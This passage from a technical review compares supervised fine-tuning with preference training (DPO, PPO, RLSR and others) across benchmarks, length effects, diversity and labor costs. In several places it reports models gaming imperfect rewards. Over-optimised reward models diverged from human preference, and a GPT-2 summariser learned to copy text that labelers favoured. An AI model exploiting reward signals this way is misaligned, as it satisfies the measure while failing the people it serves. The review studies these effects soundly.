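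*AdaDPO* (2026) gives the clearest comparison between SFT and preference training. On the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, SFT scored 28.5% and DPO 46.4%. Longer answers cannot explain the difference, because the DPO model's answers were slightly shorter, with an average length of 1,933 against 1,976. On Arena-Hard, which has more difficult prompts, DPO raised the win rate from 26.3% to 42.9%, again with shorter answers. Under the Elo assumption, both results imply that the judge would prefer the DPO model to the SFT model about 68% of the time.

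Preference training can even make answers much shorter. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a released chat model, against a reward model. It used either GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, or DPPO, the paper's own method.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length |
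|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.4 | 69.4 | 3,147 |
| After GRPO | 77.1 | 72.2 | 1,756 |
| After DPPO | 80.9 | 79.9 | 2,003 |

GRPO improved the length-controlled win rate by almost 18 points but the raw win rate by less than three. The two differ because GRPO's answers were 44% shorter than the starting model's, and the length correction offsets the judge's preference for longer answers. How large GRPO's improvement is depends on how much users mind long answers. DPPO's gain is less ambiguous because it improved the raw win rate by more than ten points.

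This experiment measures the effect of more preference training on a finished chat model, so it doesn't compare preference training with SFT. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) has the same limitation. Every preference method it tested improved on the starting model it labels "SFT-Base", but that model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences.

The source of the comparisons still affects length. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained models with DPO on two sets of preferences. One set used GPT-4o's choice of the better answer, and the other used a simple rule that the larger model's answer is better. The model trained on GPT-4o's choices wrote answers about 200 characters longer, and the paper suggests that the extra length explains its poor score on AlpacaEval 2.

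The measured gain also depends on when training stops. The trust-region paper reports results from step 150 because later versions scored lower on AlpacaEval, even though their rewards kept rising. In AlpacaFarm, PPO usually performed best very early in a run of 390 steps. Stiennon and colleagues found that after enough optimisation against an early reward model, its scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. Researchers who choose the best checkpoint using the same benchmark they report will somewhat overstate the benefit.

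### Unfamiliar inputs and less varied answers

A model can do well on prompts like those in its training data and poorly on others. Stiennon and colleagues checked for this by having models they had trained only on Reddit posts summarize news articles. Labelers rated the summaries from 1 to 7. All the models in the table have 6.7 billion parameters.

| Source of the news summary | Average length (characters) | Rating |
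|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, with example summaries in its prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| SFT on Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
| RLHF on Reddit summaries | 175 | 5.25 |
| SFT on news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| News sites' own highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

On news articles, the SFT model trained on Reddit posts was rated slightly below the pretrained model. The RLHF model did almost as well as a model fine-tuned on news summaries, with much shorter summaries. These were still 48 characters longer than the Reddit SFT model's. Ratings rose by 0.38 points per additional 100 characters for the SFT model and by 0.87 for the RLHF model, so length might explain between a fifth and a half of the 0.84-point gap between them. The test also has an obvious weakness, since copying the first three sentences of the article beat every model.

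Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) evaluated models at each stage of training in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They report that RLHF did better than SFT on unfamiliar inputs but produced less varied outputs.

More recent work has challenged the claim that reinforcement learning generally transfers better than SFT. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of SFT's apparent memorisation to training on fixed prompts. SFT matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making benchmarks when the prompts varied and the demonstrations included worked reasoning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that SFT could transfer better than reinforcement learning when SFT used a carefully mixed dataset and both methods had the same budget of sampled answers. Neither paper tests RLHF on open-ended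 helpfulness, but they suggest that Stiennon and colleagues' supervised model may have transferred poorly because its demonstrations all came from one website.

Less variety could matter to users even if it doesn't affect win rates. Someone who asks for ten story ideas would notice if they were nearly the same, but judges see only one answer from each model, so they cannot tell how much its answers vary.

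SFT can reduce variety too, and preference training does not always do so. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured how many distinct word sequences a model's answers contained at successive stages of training. On XSum, a set of news articles, the score fell from 1.09 for the base model to 0.99 after SFT and 0.77 after DPO. On creative writing, it fell from 1.16 to 1.02 after SFT, then rose slightly to 1.05 after DPO. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a version of RLHF that directly rewarded variety produced more varied summaries than ordinary PPO, by 18% for a 1-billion-parameter model and 14% for a 3-billion-parameter one.

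### The case for demonstrations alone

Some SFT models have beaten models trained with RLHF. *LIMA* (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 carefully selected examples, without preference training. Judges tended to prefer its answers to those of Davinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. They tended to favor the LIMA model by a larger margin over an Alpaca model of the same size that was trained on 52 times as much data.

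LIMA did worse against newer systems. Judges preferred Google's Bard 42% of the time and rated LIMA at least as good the other 58%. Claude and GPT-4 generally gave better answers, although GPT-4, as a judge, rated LIMA's answer above its own 19% of the time. LIMA also responded safely to only six of ten prompts with malicious intent, and was more likely to fail when that intent was implicit.

The comparison with Alpaca supports the view that the quality of demonstrations matters more than their number. So does AlpacaFarm, whose model learned no more from 52,000 examples than from 10,000. LIMA's win over Davinci003 is weaker evidence against RLHF. The two started from different base models, so the win shows only that good demonstrations and a strong base model can outperform an older RLHF system. Nobody had trained LIMA itself on preferences to see whether it would improve.

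People can also mistake the style of a good answer for its substance, which is a further reason for caution. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined fine-tuning open models on the outputs of commercial ones such as ChatGPT. This improved the open models' style and their ability to follow instructions, but did much less for factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Crowdworkers had trouble seeing the remaining differences from the commercial models.

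This finding makes any high score for an SFT model less impressive if the judges were crowdworkers making quick choices. Alpaca is itself an imitation model, so AlpacaFarm's jump from 6.5% to 44.3% may partly reflect better style. But the same kind of judges measured the gain from PPO, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn to favor whatever impressed them. The judges' errors could inflate the scores of both methods, and it is unclear which would benefit more.

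### Did anyone equalise the human labor?

None of the main human-feedback experiments gave SFT and RLHF the same amount of human work. Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of labeler hours on comparisons. They acknowledge that a fair test would have needed a similar amount of labeler time for collecting high-quality demonstrations, which they considered prohibitively expensive. Dubois and colleagues held annotation costs constant, but only among the methods that learn from comparisons.

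The AlpacaFarm researchers paid about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons, or 30 cents each. At the workers' median wage of $21 an hour, 30 cents pays for about 51 seconds of work, which is enough time to choose between two short answers but seldom enough to write a good one, so the same money would have bought far fewer than 10,000 human demonstrations.

WebGPT's results suggest that SFT would have needed roughly 34,000 demonstrations, instead of 6,000, to match PPO. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of demonstrations raised the SFT model's reward score by about 0.13, on a scale where a one-point lead corresponds to a 73% win rate. PPO's 58% win rate over SFT corresponds to a lead of 0.32, or about two and a half doublings.

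If a comparison took as much work as a demonstration, the researchers could have collected 16,000 more demonstrations instead of the 16,000 comparisons used for the reward model, for a total of 22,000. On the same trend, a model trained on that many would beat the original SFT model about 56% of the time, nearly as often as PPO did. If a comparison took half as much work, the figure would be about 54%. Best-of-64 sampling would keep a clear lead in either case. This calculation extends the trend well beyond the tested range and relies on a reward model's scores instead of people's choices, so it can only suggest that unequal labor explains a good part of PPO's advantage.

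*Balancing the Budget* (2025) studies the trade-off between supervised and preference-based training, and explains why a comparison should hold annotation costs equal. It cites an estimate of 50 cents to a dollar for a person to annotate one example. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a graphics processor that rented for $1.75 an hour, or less than a fiftieth of a cent per example. The annotation estimate does not distinguish between writing an answer and comparing two, although a fair test would need to account for the difference in cost. Computing can also be a substantial expense in reinforcement learning, however. Stiennon and colleagues needed the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 320 days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter model with PPO.

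## Does the gain come from the preferences or from the reinforcement learning?

When OpenAI went from its SFT model to InstructGPT, it both added human rankings to the data and replaced imitation with reinforcement learning. Later experiments that made only one of these changes show that either can improve on ordinary SFT. Using preferences without reinforcement learning seems to bring most of the gain in helpfulness, and PPO usually adds a little more.

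The table sorts methods by the data used in the last stage of training and the algorithm that learns from it.

| Data | Supervised-style loss | On-policy reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | SFT | RLSR, Self-Rewarding PPO |
| Preferences or ratings | DPO, SFT on highly rated answers | PPO with a reward model |

OpenAI's test compared the top-left cell of this table with the bottom-right cell. The other two cells let us separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithm, although most models in the bottom row had also learned from demonstrations earlier.

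### Preferences without reinforcement learning

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It relies on the fact that the changes in a language model's probabilities define a reward. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$\text{loss}(\pi) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

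Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is a fixed copy of the starting model, which has usually been through SFT. This is the loss OpenAI used for its reward model, with $\beta$ times the log of a probability ratio in place of each reward.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer 7.4 times as probable and the rejected one one-twentieth as probable. The logarithms are then about 2 and −3. Their difference is 5, which multiplied by 0.1 is 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.47.

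The loss depends only on the difference, so it would also be 0.47 if the preferred answer became 148 times less probable and the rejected one 22,000 times less probable. The probability taken from these two answers has to go to others, which may be ones that nobody has judged. PPO is less exposed to this problem because it samples from the current model, so the reward model scores whatever answers have become common, though it can still score them wrongly.

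*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this tendency to favor answers outside the comparison data is a basic limitation of DPO. PPO did better in all the paper's experiments, which ranged from dialogue to competitive programming. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a much smaller difference between the algorithms, and larger gains from improving the preference data. PPO's advantage was at most 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 points in general domains, whereas better data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points.

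AlpacaFarm, the small public counterpart to the InstructGPT experiment, tested three of the table's four cells with the same base model. With simulated preferences and judges, DPO and PPO improved on SFT by the same amount, so the gain did not require reinforcement learning. However, AlpacaFarm did not test DPO with human judges.

Replacing DPO with PPO also changes the training data, since ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set of answers and PPO learns from new answers the model generates during training. Swamy and colleagues improved summaries by generating new answers while keeping DPO's loss, so some of PPO's advantage may come from the new answers rather than the algorithm itself.

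### Copying only the answers that people liked

A simpler way to use preferences is to keep only the answers that people liked and run ordinary SFT on them. Unlike DPO, this method discards the rejected answers, along with any evidence of what to avoid.

In AlpacaFarm, more SFT on the preferred answer from each pair did not help, but SFT on the answers that a reward model ranked highest among many samples helped a little. The better of two answers can still be mediocre, which may explain the difference. With human judges, even SFT on the top-ranked answers achieved little of PPO's gain.

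OpenAI used a strict filter of this kind in its commercial models. According to an index of models it later published for researchers, OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 with a method called FeedME, which meant SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model-written answers that labelers had rated seven out of seven for overall quality. It used PPO with a reward model for text-davinci-003. Before the index was published, many people had concluded that the models they were using had gone through PPO, because OpenAI announced in January 2022 that InstructGPT models were the default on its interface, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* described a method that ended with PPO.

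In a 2023 list of its models, OpenAI described text-davinci-002 as about as capable as text-davinci-003, even though only text-davinci-003 had gone through reinforcement learning. This suggests that ratings and imitation can produce much of the gain without reinforcement learning. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because OpenAI said it generally used the best datasets available at the time, so the two models may also have differed in their training data.

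Jan Leike said that the highly rated answers used to train text-davinci-002 came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. OpenAI did not specify how it had trained those earlier models. If some had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 learned to copy the results of reinforcement learning even though its own training involved none.

### A side effect wrongly blamed on RLHF

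Confusion over these models led to a mistaken explanation of mode collapse, a real problem in which a model puts most of its probability on a few outputs where a base model would spread it more widely. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, for example, text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. In 2022 a writer who goes by Janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, originally titled *Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF*.

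Janus then learned from several people that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and corrected the title and introduction. The observations were still valid, but as evidence about a kind of SFT. Janus had discussed the behavior with dozens of people over several months, and none had questioned whether RLHF caused it.

A follow-up from the AI safety company Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, ran similar prompts on text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and their shared base model, code-davinci-002. It measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. The PPO model, text-davinci-003, did not collapse to 97 on the original prompt. Across four prompts, two from the original post and two written as computer code, the base model did not consistently have the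 highest entropy.

The post also tested another of Janus's examples, a story in which text-davinci-002 had kept making a character leave. An older base model, davinci, often ended the story the same way, so fine-tuning may not have caused this pattern either.

These tests used only a few prompts, and later notes on the post weakened its conclusion. The notes cited OpenAI's GPT-4 report, in which RLHF made the model's probabilities less well calibrated, so they matched its actual accuracy less closely. One commenter found that text-davinci-003 wrote far less varied poetry than text-davinci-002, and objected that next-token entropy can miss this kind of repetition. A model might phrase each sentence of a story in many ways and still end every story with a wedding. The researchers had tried to compare whole answers by the distance between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's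 meaning), but gave up because similar answers came out far apart.

The Conjecture post suggests that RLHF might preserve more variety than SFT because its KL penalty keeps the model close to the base model. This argument is weaker for the InstructGPT recipe, in which the penalty keeps the model close to a version already trained on demonstrations. If SFT has made that version's outputs less varied, the penalty helps keep them that way. The episode shows that SFT on selected answers can cause mode collapse, but it doesn't rule out that RLHF can cause it too.

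### Reinforcement learning on demonstrations

The remaining cell of the table combines demonstrations with reinforcement learning. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) scores a model's own answers against a demonstration instead of training the model to copy it. The model generates eight answers to a prompt, and an embedding model converts each answer and the demonstration into vectors, or lists of numbers. The reward for an answer is the cosine similarity between its vector and the demonstration's, which is highest when the two point in the same direction. An answer that expresses the same meaning in different words can therefore earn a high reward, although SFT would penalize the different wording.

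The researchers trained three base models on 100,000 examples from each of two instruction-tuning datasets, TULU and INFINITY. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates, in percent, for the version of RLSR that used the larger of two embedding models.

| Base model | Data | SFT | RLSR | SFT, then RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | TULU | 4.1 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | TULU | 8.3 | 14.2 | 17.5 |
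| Qwen, 32 billion | TULU | 14.1 | 20.1 | 20.5 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | INFINITY | 14.9 | 10.8 | 30.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | INFINITY | 21.0 | 30.4 | 31.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | INFINITY | 37.1 | 42.2 | 46.5 |

RLSR beat SFT in five of the six cases, and SFT followed by RLSR did best in all six. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve on imitation without any human comparisons. But the choice of dataset often mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Switching from TULU to INFINITY raised the largest model's SFT score by 23 points, whereas replacing SFT with RLSR added about five or six.

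Some of the improvement also depends on the correction for length. On TULU, answers were 28% to 49% shorter after RLSR than after SFT, and the raw win rates barely changed. For the largest model, the raw rate fell from 10.9% to 10.4%. The results on INFINITY are more convincing for the two Qwen models, whose raw win rates rose by about 15 and 14 points, and the smaller model's answers were only about 5% longer than after SFT.

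The exception in the table, Llama on INFINITY, points to a weakness of learning only from a model's own answers. The base Llama model rambled, averaging more than 26,000 characters per answer, so it probably produced few good answers to reinforce. On IFEval, which tests explicit instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, Llama trained on TULU scored 58.4 with SFT but only 13.7 with RLSR, below the base model's 18.0. A reward for similar meaning gives little credit for obeying a format rule. SFT followed by RLSR scored 65.8, so reinforcement learning helped once the demonstrations had taught the model what to do.

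RLSR mostly avoided the drop in TruthfulQA scores that SFT caused. The largest model scored 57.8 before training, 48.6 after SFT on TULU and 58.7 after RLSR. SFT on INFINITY slightly raised the same model's score, to 58.5, so the drop after SFT on TULU was at least partly due to the demonstrations in that dataset.

The SFT baseline may have been weaker than it needed to be. Wang and colleagues tuned RLSR's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, separately for the Llama and Qwen models, but used a single SFT learning rate for all the models. SFT on TULU cut Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 65.4 to 57.0, which suggests the training was too aggressive for that model. RLSR also changes the source of feedback as well as the algorithm, because its embedding model brings in knowledge from its own training about which texts mean the same thing, and SFT doesn't have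 access to that knowledge.

### A reward taken from the SFT model itself

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, needed neither comparisons nor an embedding model. They fine-tuned a base model on demonstrations and then ran PPO with the reward

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_{SFT}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{base}(y\mid x)}$$

The reward for an answer is positive if SFT made the answer more probable and negative if SFT made it less probable. DPO uses the same kind of implicit reward, but here the model has learned it from demonstrations.

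If the KL penalty uses the SFT model as its reference, the formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{SFT}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{SFT}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{base}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose SFT doubles the probability of one answer from 0.10 to 0.20 and halves that of another from 0.10 to 0.05. The SFT model is now four times as likely to give the first answer as the second. With $\beta$ at 0.5, one of the values the researchers used, PPO would ideally multiply the first probability by four and divide the second by four, making the first answer 64 times as likely as the second. The method pushes the model further in the direction SFT already moved it. It adds no information about what people want, but it can apply what the model learned from the demonstrations to new prompts.

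Zhang and colleagues ran SFT on 326,000 examples from an earlier TULU collection. They then ran PPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, without using its preferences. In another version, they added SFT on 9,000 GPT-4 answers to UltraFeedback prompts before PPO. The table shows the results on AlpacaEval.

| Base model and SFT data | Length-controlled win rate (%), SFT → PPO | Raw win rate (%), SFT → PPO |
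|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TULU | 9.0 → 12.5 | 4.6 → 13.2 |
| LLaMA3-8B, TULU | 9.5 → 11.9 | 5.0 → 8.0 |
| Mistral-7B, TULU and GPT-4 answers | 22.6 → 21.7 | 16.2 → 21.2 |
| LLaMA3-8B, TULU and GPT-4 answers | 19.7 → 19.2 | 14.3 → 23.5 |

With TULU alone, PPO improved both the raw and the length-controlled win rates. After SFT on the GPT-4 answers, PPO raised the raw win rate but slightly lowered the length-controlled rate, so the raw gains may come mostly from longer answers. SFT on the 9,000 GPT-4 answers raised the length-controlled rates by 10 to 14 points, several times as much as PPO did in any row.

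PPO did help on other tests. With TULU alone, it raised LLaMA's score on IFEval, under strict marking, from 28.3 to 37.4. More SFT was not a good substitute. Running SFT for six passes through the data instead of two cut Mistral's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 46.5 to 29.0, while PPO left it about the same, at 46.9. But PPO lowered LLaMA's accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 25.7 to 18.3 when the prompt asked for worked reasoning.

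The researchers also ran PPO on LLaMA with a publicly available reward model trained on preferences. The resulting model scored 30.2 on IFEval, compared with 37.4 for the model trained with the reward derived from SFT. IFEval checks compliance with exact rules, which human judges may barely notice when they compare two answers. The researchers give no AlpacaEval result for the preference-trained version, so this comparison is not a direct test of whether preferences improve helpfulness.

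Zhang and colleagues also compared their method, Self-Rewarding PPO, with SPIN, which applies DPO to demonstrations. They describe SPIN as an improvement on SFT, but in their results SPIN averaged 28.3 over four benchmarks, compared with 30.0 for SFT and 32.4 for Self-Rewarding PPO. SPIN can use only prompts that come with demonstrations, whereas PPO also had the UltraFeedback prompts, so some of PPO's lead over SPIN may come from the prompts and not the algorithm.

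### Does SFT memorize where reinforcement learning generalizes?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) made a broader case for reinforcement learning itself. In one test, a card game, models had to combine four numbers into a formula that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. When the researchers changed these values to 11, 12 and 13, models trained with SFT did badly, while models that had reinforcement learning after SFT did better.

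*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* reproduced the failure and looked for its cause, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The researchers used SFT to train a model to solve Sokoban with the commands up, down, left and right. When they then told it to use 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead, its success rate fell to zero. But when they gave it the new instructions and scored its answers by the old commands, it succeeded 93% of the time. The model could still solve the puzzle, but it had learned to ignore an instruction that never changed in training.

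The remedy was to give the commands new random names in each training example. The table shows the Qwen model's success rates in percent. The harder puzzle has a larger grid and two boxes instead of one.

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Numbered commands | Harder puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT on answers, varied commands | 91 | 89 | 9 |
| SFT with worked reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 |
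| SFT with worked reasoning, varied commands | 100 | 98 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 90 | 69 | 10 |

Varied prompts solved the problem with new instructions but not with harder puzzles, for which the model needed demonstrations of the reasoning. Adding a penalty to SFT for moving the model away from its starting point also helped with new instructions, but less than varied prompts did.

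SFT's success in this experiment still depended on reinforcement learning, because the worked reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, after reinforcement learning on each task. The researchers kept only its correct solutions. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can teach a model what another model learned through reinforcement learning, but not that human demonstrations would have worked as well. The reinforcement learning baseline was also weak in places. With Llama, it solved only 43% of the familiar Sokoban puzzles, compared with 92% for the simplest form of SFT.

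*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) takes a position between the two. It tracked performance on the card game throughout training. With the changed card values, Llama's accuracy rose to 17.5% early in SFT and then fell to 9.0%, even as it kept improving under the familiar rules. Reinforcement learning brought it back to 15.4%. Qwen's accuracy fell from 19.7% to 17.1% during SFT, and reinforcement learning returned it to 19.7%. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning mainly restores abilities that excessive SFT has damaged, and that it can't restore them fully if SFT has gone on too long.

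In both cases, stopping SFT earlier would have given the same or better accuracy under the new rules. The gain from reinforcement learning therefore depends on which SFT checkpoint it is compared with. Jin and colleagues could also recover 70 to 80% of the performance on the changed game without further training, by restoring some of the main directions in the model's weights to their earlier state.

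This evidence is preliminary. The paper is an unfinished draft that still contains the researchers' notes to themselves, and the accuracies are all low. The reported percentages are all consistent with a test of 234 problems. If the test was that size, Qwen's recovery amounts to six more correct answers, which could easily be chance.

Most of this dispute concerns tasks whose answers a program can check. The program rewards a correct formula reliably, but a reward model trained on human comparisons is often wrong, and a task like explaining the Moon landing to a child has no single correct answer. Results from card games and Sokoban can show how the two algorithms handle unfamiliar instructions, but not whether people would find the resulting answers more helpful.

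The finding about varied prompts may still apply to InstructGPT, because its SFT data contained far fewer customer prompts than its PPO data. Some of the apparent advantage of preferences or reinforcement learning could therefore come from training on a wider range of requests, which the two-by-two table leaves out.

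## What happens when the demonstrations are left out?

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning started from a model that had already learned to answer requests. A base model may not answer them at all. GPT-3, for example, continued the Moon landing prompt with more requests. This matters because reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model samples. Suppose 1% of a base model's samples are usable answers and the algorithm draws eight per prompt. The chance of getting at least one usable answer is $1 - 0.99^8$, or about 8%. If a usable answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, the model learns nothing from the other 92% of prompts.

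A reward model trained on preferences eases this problem because it can score some bad answers higher than others. It may prefer a bad answer about the Moon to a bad answer about evolution, so the language model can improve in small steps. But comparing two lists of further requests gives little information about what a good explanation looks like. A reward model trained on better answers may also score such lists unreliably.

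How much this matters depends on what the starting model can already do, and the best-known experiments without demonstrations began from very different models.

### Games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues had the hardest starting point because their agents began with random parameters and had seen neither demonstrations nor any other data. In eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons still brought the agents close to those trained on the true reward. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Random movement is probably a good enough start for such tasks because one failed attempt usually looks a little better than another.

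Results were more mixed on seven Atari video games, for which people supplied 5,500 comparisons. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent rarely overtook another car by chance, so it learned little from simulated judgments based on the game's score. Human labelers also favored clips in which it got closer to overtaking, and it learned to play from their judgments. With human feedback, the agent never learned to beat the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to judge.

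Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, directly tested what demonstrations add. An expert game tester played between three and nine rounds of each of nine games. Some agents learned to imitate this play before training on comparisons, while others trained only on comparisons. In most runs, a program with access to the game's score made the comparisons, up to 6,800 per game.

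The table gives average scores with all 6,800 comparisons. For the last column, the researchers also generated comparisons automatically by treating the expert's clips as better than the agent's early ones.

| Game | Expert | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
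| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Demonstrations also helped greatly in the ninth game, Hero. Without them, more comparisons brought no improvement. Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye are all hard to explore. In the last two, points are so rare that most pairs of clips contain none. The simulated judge rates these pairs as equal, and even thousands of such judgments provide almost no information about how to play.

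A little expert play solved much of this problem. At the recorded speed, the five demonstrations of Montezuma's Revenge lasted about 20 minutes in total. Making 6,800 comparisons would take about nine hours at the rate of 750 an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume. Each comparison provides at most about one bit of information, whereas a demonstration shows a sequence of useful actions. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance.

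Demonstrations did not help in every game. The expert played Enduro poorly, and agents that had imitated this play did worse than agents trained on comparisons alone. In Breakout, the expert never used the best strategy, tunneling behind the wall, so automatically preferring the expert's clips lowered the score. Still, Ibarz and colleagues' agents trained with demonstrations and about 1,000 comparisons beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games.

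Every run with human annotators also used demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't show how well people would have taught the agents without them. Even with demonstrations, human feedback could backfire. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

### Summaries from GPT-2

A pretrained language model has a large advantage over an agent that starts at random because it already writes fluent text. For some tasks, that is nearly enough. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Their starting model had already trained on books, so it could continue a story and had to learn only which continuations people liked. With about 5,000 judgments, each choosing the best of four continuations, the trained model beat the starting model 88% of the time on cheerfulness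 and 86% on description. Using 20,000 judgments made no clear difference.

Summarizing was harder. The researchers gave GPT-2 a Reddit post or a news article followed by "TL;DR:", which internet users write before a short summary. One model went straight from this prompt to reinforcement learning with 60,000 human judgments. Another trained on human-written summaries first, then had the same amount of reinforcement learning. This comparison is a rare direct test of whether human demonstrations improve RLHF for a language model.

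The labelers preferred the model that had never trained on the human-written summaries to the one with the supervised start, choosing it 80% of the time on Reddit posts and 74% on news. They also preferred it to the human-written summaries themselves, by 96% to 4% on Reddit and 84% to 16% on news.

These figures are less impressive given that the model had learned to copy. It copied 71% of its sentences whole from the source on Reddit and 98% on news, compared with 6% and 30% for the model with the supervised start. Labelers preferred a simple copy of the source's first three sentences to the trained model's summary 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news.

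Each cell in the table gives the figure for Reddit posts first, then the one for news. The researchers judged accuracy themselves on 30 summaries of each kind. The other measure is the average ROUGE score against the human-written summaries.

| Training | Accurate summaries out of 30 | Average ROUGE score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with the prompt only | 6 / 6 | 10.6 / 20.6 |
| SFT | 8 / 19 | 11.9 / 31.1 |
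| Reinforcement learning only | 26 / 29 | 11.2 / 28.7 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 11 / 20 | 12.5 / 31.6 |

Without demonstrations, the model copied sentences from the article, which usually remain true, so its summaries were far more accurate. The model trained with demonstrations paraphrased, but it often swapped names or combined sentences in ways that made them false. Starting with supervised training gave the best ROUGE scores, but ROUGE measures similarity to human-written summaries like those the model had trained on.

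Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-2 sometimes copied, and its copied summaries were accurate. The instructions penalized inaccuracy and redundancy but not copying, so reinforcement learning made copying more common. They also suspect that some labelers looked mainly for copied text because this is a quick way to check accuracy. When choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post, labelers agreed with the researchers only 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

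The starting model therefore affected how quickly training succeeded and determined which of several ways to please the labelers it found. GPT-2 could already copy, while the supervised model had learned to paraphrase and mostly kept doing so. The starting model also supplies the summaries that labelers compare, so the two reward models probably learned from different examples. The labelers' preferences support leaving the demonstrations out, but starting from the supervised model would have been better for anyone who wanted a summary in new words.

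### Anthropic's assistant and context distillation

Shortly after OpenAI published InstructGPT, Anthropic trained a general assistant without demonstrations written by its labelers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the fine-tuning as purely reinforcement learning. However, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, had been through context distillation before this fine-tuning. Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it previously behaved with one.

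The method begins with a long prompt containing example conversations in which an assistant is helpful, honest and harmless. A base model that reads these before a user's request tends to continue in the same way. But processing the examples again for every request wastes computing, so developers train the model to reproduce their effect. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) credits the method to Askell and colleagues in 2021 and gives the loss as

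$$\text{loss}(\theta) = D\big(P(X\mid C)\,\|\,P_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is the text that follows it, $P(X\mid C)$ is the probability the original model assigns to $X$ given the prompt, and $P_\theta(X)$ is the probability the new model assigns to $X$ without the prompt. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose the original model begins its reply to a question with "Sure" 60% of the time when the example conversations come first, but only 5% of the time without them. Distillation moves the new model's rate without the conversations from 5% towards 60%.

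This distillation is a form of supervised training, since SFT on many answers sampled from the prompted model would have the same target. Unlike in InstructGPT, the target comes from the model itself, so perfect distillation would only match the prompted model. Bai and colleagues found that their distilled model performed about as well as a plain model with the prompt, and they consider the step much closer to prompting than to InstructGPT's supervised stage.

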